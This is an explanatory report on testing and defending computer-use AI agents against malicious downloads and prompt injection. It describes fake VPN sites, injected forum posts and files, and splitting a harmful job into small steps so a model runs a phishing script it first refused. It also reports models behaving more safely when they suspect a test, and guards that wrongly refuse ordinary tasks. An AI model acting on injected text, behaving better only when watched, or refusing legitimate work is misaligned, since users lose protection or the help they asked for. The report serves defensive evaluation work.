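Suppose an agent has a 50% attack success rate under this rule on 100 tasks, each run three times. The attack then worked at least once on 50 tasks. The average success rate per run could be anywhere from 16.7% (50 of the 300 runs), if the attack worked exactly once on each of those tasks, to 50% (150 runs), if it worked every time. If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, the rate would be about 20.6%.

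Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different risks. A person who asks once for a VPN client faces the per-run rate. When an attacker can try the same trick on an agent several times, the risk is closer to the any-of-three rate. Comparing one kind of figure with the other can mislead. An agent that ran harmful files in 10% of independent runs would score 27.1% under the any-of-three rule, and might look worse than an agent with a per-run rate of 20%.

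False alarms add up over repeated checks. *WAInjectBench* (2025) reports a detector that wrongly flagged about 2.5% of harmless pieces of text. The web pages in one of its datasets contained an average of 6.7 pieces each, so if the errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 15.5% of the pages. An agent that checked a site, a file and an installer separately could likewise refuse a lot of legitimate software, even if each check had a low false alarm rate.

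### How many downloads are enough?

Small tests can't reliably distinguish good agents from mediocre ones. Suppose agent A refused 9 out of 10 harmful files and agent B refused 7. If the two agents were equally careful, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. A test would need about 62 harmful downloads per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between refusal rates of 90% and 70%. Bagmar and Saraf note that a score of 6 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%, and they avoid drawing conclusions from small differences between scores like these.

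Low false refusal rates take even more work to establish. Four of the six models in ScamWorld completed all 53 legitimate tasks, but a model with that result could still have a false refusal rate of about 5%. A researcher would need about 100 legitimate downloads in a row without a refusal to be 95% confident that the rate was below 3%.

These calculations assume a different download each time, and some downloads are much harder to judge than others. In ScamWorld, 186 of the 363 scam sites fooled none of the models, while the hardest fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the failures. A test with only the easy half would have found almost no failures. Testing 50 different programs twice each is therefore usually better than testing 10 programs ten times each.

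When a test pairs each harmful download with a legitimate one, the most informative pairs are those in which the agent treats the two files differently. For example, an agent given 40 pairs might run both files in 30 pairs, refuse both in 4, run only the legitimate file in 5 and run only the harmful one in 1. Although this test includes 80 downloads, only the last six pairs provide evidence that the agent can tell the files apart. If it couldn't, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur in those six pairs about 22% of the time.

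### Does the agent know it is a test?

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would for a real user. The suspicion can come from an unrealistic environment or from the task itself, a distinction that *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes from earlier work. A desktop with no personal files and a browser with no history make the environment unrealistic. The task itself can raise suspicion if, for example, it involves a VPN site with so many red flags that the agent may doubt anyone would really make it.

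Some models say in their reasoning that they may be in a test, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in 70% of its ScamWorld runs. Wu and colleagues removed every run in which a model mentioned an evaluation, found that no rate changed by more than 8 percentage points, and concluded that these suspicions don't explain their main results. But a change of 8 points would be large for a model that falls for 11% or 18% of the scams, and the check can't detect suspicions that a model didn't express.

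*SayDo* (2026), which tested models in control of simulated robots, reports a larger difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking, or noticing a hazard may make it more likely both to suspect a test and to avoid the hazard. Suspicion doesn't always help. In one run, a model poured a substance because it decided that the test probably called for it.

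Pairing removes some of this problem. If the desktop looks artificial, it looks equally artificial when the agent installs the genuine VPN client, so any extra caution should also appear as false refusals. Pairing doesn't control for suspicion that only the harmful site arouses, which is another reason to include polished harmful files. Researchers can also make the desktop look lived-in, with old documents and a browsing history, or start from a recording of real work and introduce the download partway through. They could then run the same pairs on a bare desktop and check whether the agent is less careful on the lived-in one.

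## Which defences stop harmful files and still allow useful work?

The defences that stop the most attacks also tend to block much ordinary work. Developers can tell an agent to be careful, train it to resist manipulation, add a second model to correct it, or design the system so that a stranger's text can't direct it. They can also use older safeguards such as approval prompts and sandboxes. The experiments mostly test attacks in general, so only some of the results concern harmful files.

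### Safety instructions

The easiest defence to add is an extra paragraph in the agent's standing instructions. Ding and colleagues added one telling agents to identify and refuse harmful actions. They tested it on 50 tasks from OS-BLIND, in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out leads to harm.

| Agent | Attack success without the instruction | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
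| Claude 4.5 Opus | 100% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 98% | 84% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 96% | 90% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 100% | 100% |

The instruction did little for UI-TARS and nothing for EvoCUA, both small open models trained for computer use. It seems to have helped Opus most, but the researchers drew the 50 tasks from 89 that Opus had failed in all three of its original runs, so its failure rate was certain to start at 100%. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so Opus might have done better in a second set of runs even without the instruction.

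However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement under OS-BLIND's any-of-three rule. Even if Opus had only a 50% chance of failing each task on each run, it would get through three new runs without failing on only about 6 of the 50 tasks (12.5%). With the instruction, it did so on 25. Testing only the tasks Opus found hardest may also have made the instruction look weaker than it is.

All 50 tasks were harmful, so the comparison doesn't show how much ordinary work the instruction blocked.

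Another problem is that Claude rarely reconsidered an OS-BLIND task once it had started. When it refused, it nearly always did so at the first step, but an agent looking for a VPN client would reach a fake site only after a search and several clicks.

Dividing work between models can also weaken a model's safety training. In one example from Ding and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised a phishing email and refused to download or run the attached script. When another model broke the same job into small steps and passed them on, Sonnet downloaded the script and ran it. On 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but not as part of such a team, giving it the list of steps instead of the user's request raised attack success from 27.9% to 79.1%. Each step looked harmless, and the list no longer made the user's purpose clear.

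### What the developers' figures measure

Developers also train their models to ignore instructions from web pages and documents, and publish the results of their own test attacks. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that adapted its methods over 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks worked against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks more than the choice of model did, but these rates don't measure how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate browsing.

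Results for desktop control have been worse. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, included tests on a system with a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

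If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, attacks would have succeeded in almost every case within 200 attempts. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. The 200-attempt figures are more relevant when an attacker can keep changing a malicious page.

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The result of 0 in 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. It also doesn't cover full desktop control, only browsers, where Anthropic's safeguards had already done well. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved,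 according to The Decoder.

These percentages combine different kinds of harm, so none of them measures how often agents run harmful files. Some of the attacks may have involved downloads, since Anthropic lists downloading files among the browser actions that an attacker can exploit. The Opus 5 system card's summary of agent safety tests lists malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection, but has no separate category for untrusted files.

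In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, outside researchers Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) ran Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 10 difficult tasks with Anthropic's default safeguards switched on. Opus 5 resisted all 10 attacks and completed all 10 tasks. Sonnet 5 fell for two attacks, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating the user's colleague. The user had already asked it to send the report, so the attacker's emails only had to supply a false address and didn't need to request anything unusual. A fake download page works in much the same way.

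### Correcting the agent's reasoning

MirrorGuard (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an add-on that tries to correct an agent before it acts. Many agents write a short note about what to do next, then choose an action based on it. MirrorGuard uses a separate, fairly small model trained to read each note along with the current screenshot and the agent's earlier steps. If the note looks unsafe, MirrorGuard rewrites it, and the agent chooses its action based on the new version.

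For example, an agent might plan to run a file it has just downloaded. MirrorGuard could change the plan so that the agent checks the web address first and carries on if it is right. A guard that only blocked the action would end the task.

The researchers trained MirrorGuard on 24,383 examples from a text simulation of a computer, so they didn't need to run anything dangerous. About 61% of the examples contained unsafe reasoning, and the rest came from safe tasks, to discourage the model from refusing everything. One rule in the simulation banned downloading untrusted programs. In one example, the corrected reasoning described a personal Google Drive link as a possible source of malware. The suspicion is sensible, but people also share many legitimate files through Google Drive.

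In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MirrorGuard cut UI-TARS's rate of unsafe behaviour from 66.5% to 13.0% on RiOSWorld, another set of safety tests. A model about ten times as large, with the same instructions but no special training, cut it only to 48.4%. Across six agents, MirrorGuard wrongly refused an average of 2 of 39 ordinary tasks (5.13%). GuardAgent, a competing guard that blocks actions, refused 22.2%.

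Ding and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested MirrorGuard on their 50 OS-BLIND tasks. MirrorGuard cut the attack success rate from 96% to 70% on UI-TARS and from 100% to 24% on EvoCUA. But with EvoCUA it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks (47%). These 36 tasks appear to be nearly the same set that Zhang and colleagues used.

It isn't clear why MirrorGuard refused so much more often in the second study. EvoCUA wasn't among the six agents in the first study, and MirrorGuard may be worse at interpreting EvoCUA's notes, but nobody tested this explanation. A developer can't assume that a low false refusal rate with one agent will carry over to another.

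MirrorGuard could tell harmful tasks from ordinary ones to some extent. With EvoCUA, it prevented harm in all three runs on 76% of the harmful tasks and refused 47% of the ordinary ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the damage an attack would do. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, each false refusal cost $1, and each successful attack cost $5,000, MirrorGuard would prevent about $3,800 of damage per 1,000 tasks and cost about $470 in false refusals. In a sandbox where an attack cost only $200, it would prevent about $150 of damage for the same $470.

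MirrorGuard still worked well when the researchers tried to stop it from intervening by adding text that claimed an action was safe. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, compared with a rise from 33% to 63% when the untrained model was used in its place.

The evidence on downloads has an important gap, however. Zhang and colleagues left phishing websites out of their RiOSWorld tests because the sites were copies of real ones and only the web address showed they were fake, so they considered it unfair to penalise an agent for interacting with them. But a fake VPN site can also look just like the real one, and the address may be the only clue.

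Many developers also can't use MirrorGuard, because it needs to read and replace the agent's reasoning. For this reason, Ding and colleagues didn't try it on Claude. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial agents generally don't allow this access.

### Hiding untrusted content from the planner

MirrorGuard still depends on a model recognising danger. SA-CUA, which Seip and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. It uses two models. The planner chooses every action but sees only trusted content. The other, which we'll call the reader, sees the whole screen but can't click, type or run anything.

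The user first lists the websites and email contacts they trust. A trusted website may still contain strangers' posts, so SA-CUA also needs rules for separating content the site's operator controls from content others can change. A language model drafts these rules for each type of page. It is given the page's structure without the text, so the text can't influence which parts it marks as trusted. A later check uses the text, but it can only remove rules.

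Before the task begins, SA-CUA checks whether the request is specific enough. It would send back a request such as "follow the instructions on the screen", because a stranger might have written those instructions and the request contains nothing to check them against.

During the task, SA-CUA covers everything on the screen except the parts that its rules mark as trusted. On a forum page, the planner might see the browser's address bar and the site's menus, with black boxes where the posts are. SA-CUA blocks any click on a black box. If the planner needs something from a post, it requests a particular type of value from the reader, such as a date, a web address or a package name. The reader can return only that type of value, not ordinary sentences, so it can't pass on most injected instructions. The planner receives only a label until SA-CUA has checked the value.

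SA-CUA also treats a downloaded file as untrusted, because the file might contain instructions. If Codex had worked this way, its planner shouldn't have been able to read the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. This protects the planner from the file's text, but it doesn't reveal whether a program is malware.

Seip and colleagues illustrate the checks with a user who wants a Python package that prints coloured text. The agent finds a forum post recommending one called termcolor. The reader extracts the name, but the planner can't access it or use it in an installation command yet. SA-CUA can then ask a model that hasn't been given the post or the name which package prints coloured text. If the model also returns termcolor, ordinary software confirms that the two names match, and the planner can go ahead. If the post had recommended a malicious package, the names would probably have differed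 and the check would have failed.

With SA-CUA's method, an attacker can make the check fail but can't use the package's name to argue that the package is the right one. Showing a model the name and asking whether it was the right package would be simpler, but an attacker could then choose a name that contained a message to that model.

Looking up the name on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, wouldn't be enough either, because anyone can register a name there. SA-CUA does accept a name in Ubuntu's software archive, where only trusted maintainers can add packages.

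The checks also worked on a fake download address. In one test, a forum thread linked to a copy of vim-commentary, a text editor add-on, with one letter changed in the owner's name, a difference a person could easily miss. The link didn't match the address in the model's own knowledge. After one failed attempt, a GitHub search confirmed the model's address, and the agent downloaded the genuine add-on.

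All of this assumes that nobody has compromised the trusted sources. Seip and colleagues exclude such attacks from SA-CUA's guarantees, and they treat GitHub as a reliable reference even though anyone can upload software to it. If criminals replaced the real termcolor with a malicious version, the name would still match. Trusted sources can also be wrong by accident. Hertz and colleagues registered package names that genuine documentation already recommended, and a model trained on the same documentation might well confirm them.

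### What SA-CUA can still do

In one benchmark, researchers hid harmful instructions in forum posts, shared documents and chat messages across 65 tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, no attack succeeded against SA-CUA in three runs of each task, and it completed 86.2% of the users' tasks. CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that also separates the planner from untrusted content, stopped every attack too but completed only 18.5%. Its planner writes the whole plan before seeing the screen, so it often fails when the screen doesn't match the plan.

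The comparison slightly favours SA-CUA because it rejected the vague instructions in 14 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers then gave it clearer versions. Without those tasks, SA-CUA would have completed about 91% and CaMeL-CUA about 23%, so the clearer wording doesn't explain the gap.

The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B. In the second group of attacks, the attacker supplied a false value for something the user had asked for, such as a download address or a colleague's email address.

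| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 tasks with harmful instructions: attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The same 65 tasks: completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks with a false value: attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The same 78 tasks: completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 ordinary desktop tasks: completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
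| 99 ordinary web tasks: completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA's performance dropped much more on ordinary tasks with no attack, where it completed just over half as many as the unprotected agent. A developer who looked only at the 86.2% would expect it to be far more useful than it is.

Some of the lost tasks depended on information that SA-CUA had no way to check. In one, the user asked the agent to send money to a shop whose account number appeared only on an untrusted page. SA-CUA also hides more than it needs to. On 160 hand-labelled screens, it hid 62% or 77% of the trusted items, depending on which model wrote the rules. It didn't reveal any untrusted free text, so its errors were on the safe side, but the agent couldn't find some buttons it needed.

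In the 40 tasks closest to the VPN test, the user wanted the add-on vim-commentary and a forum comment offered a malicious alternative. Some of the malicious links led to an altered copy, and others would have leaked data. SA-CUA completed 83% of these tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and all of them with GPT-5.6-Luna, so it usually found the genuine add-on, which is better than refusing to install anything. It completed only 8% of the email tasks with Qwen and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

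Seip and colleagues also removed the checks on values and the rule against clicking hidden areas, but still hid untrusted content. In a single run of each task, 1 of the 65 attacks with harmful instructions and 3 of the 78 with false values succeeded. Hiding the content therefore seems to provide most of the protection, although too few attacks succeeded to show how much the checks add.

SA-CUA is also expensive. In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, its planner used 7.5 times as much text and image data as the unprotected agent. Reusing stored parts of the prompt reduced the cost to 4.2 times that of the unprotected agent. This cost might be acceptable for an agent that handles company accounts, but less so for one that compares prices.

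### Allowlists, approvals, signatures and sandboxes

Developers can also use safeguards that don't depend on a new kind of agent.

| Safeguard | What it checks | What gets through | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Whether a site is on an approved list | Harmful files on approved sites | Software from sites nobody has approved yet |
| User approval | Whether the user agrees | Anything the user approves without reading | Tasks that need an answer while the user is away |
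| Publisher signature | Who signed a file, and whether anyone has changed it since | Harmful files with a valid signature | Unsigned software from small projects |
| Sandbox | Nothing about the file, but it limits what a program can reach | Harm to anything inside the sandbox | Software that has to change the user's own computer |

An allowlist would probably have blocked the fake VPN site in the test by Li and colleagues, because nobody had a reason to approve it. It would not have protected Jules, which found malicious instructions on GitHub, a site that most programmers would have to allow. Instead of a whole website, a company could approve a particular publisher's page on GitHub, or a curated archive like Ubuntu's. An allowlist suits an office where everyone uses the same few programs, but someone who often needs obscure software would have to keep adding to it, and each addition is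 another chance to approve a bad source.

Approval prompts are more flexible because the user can allow something nobody thought to list, but people stop reading them. Seip and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and describe it as a well-known security problem, although they didn't measure it. In a Mechanical Turk experiment by Christin and colleagues, a Windows warning had no observable effect on whether people ran an unknown program, which gives the claim some support.

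Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and that one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 50 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. If by then they read only one prompt in five, they would have about an 80% chance of missing the harmful one. An agent that asked only before running new software might interrupt them once or twice a day, which would give them more reason to read each prompt.

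A prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" gives the user nothing to check. It should also show the final download address and the signer's name, which might reveal a fake. The software that displays the prompt should get these details from the browser and the file, because an agent that has already been fooled might describe the fake client as genuine.

SA-CUA avoids asking for approval during a task, which is one reason it fails when it can't check a value. It might be better to ask the user only in those cases, which would mean fewer prompts than asking about everything. In the bank transfer task, for example, the user could compare the account number with an invoice.

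A signature helps only if the agent knows whose name to expect, since an attacker can validly sign a fake VPN client too. The agent needs to learn the publisher's name from somewhere other than the download page, much as SA-CUA looks for a package name without relying on the forum post. Checking the signature could then catch an altered installer on the publisher's real website, which an allowlist would let through, but not a program that attackers had altered before the publisher signed it. The MirrorGuard and SA-CUA experiments didn't test how reliably an agent checks signatures.

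An agent can do some work in a sandbox with little inconvenience to the user. For example, it can convert a file or analyse a spreadsheet there and hand back the result. But a VPN client that runs on a remote server can't protect the traffic from the user's laptop, so the agent has to install it on the laptop.

The agent could still try the program in a disposable sandbox first. Ransomware would do no lasting harm there, and the agent might recognise it from the changes to files, as people did in the laboratory study by Lit and colleagues. The sandbox would need realistic files for the ransomware to attack. But some malware behaves normally when it detects a sandbox, or waits for days before doing anything, so a clean trial doesn't prove a program is safe.
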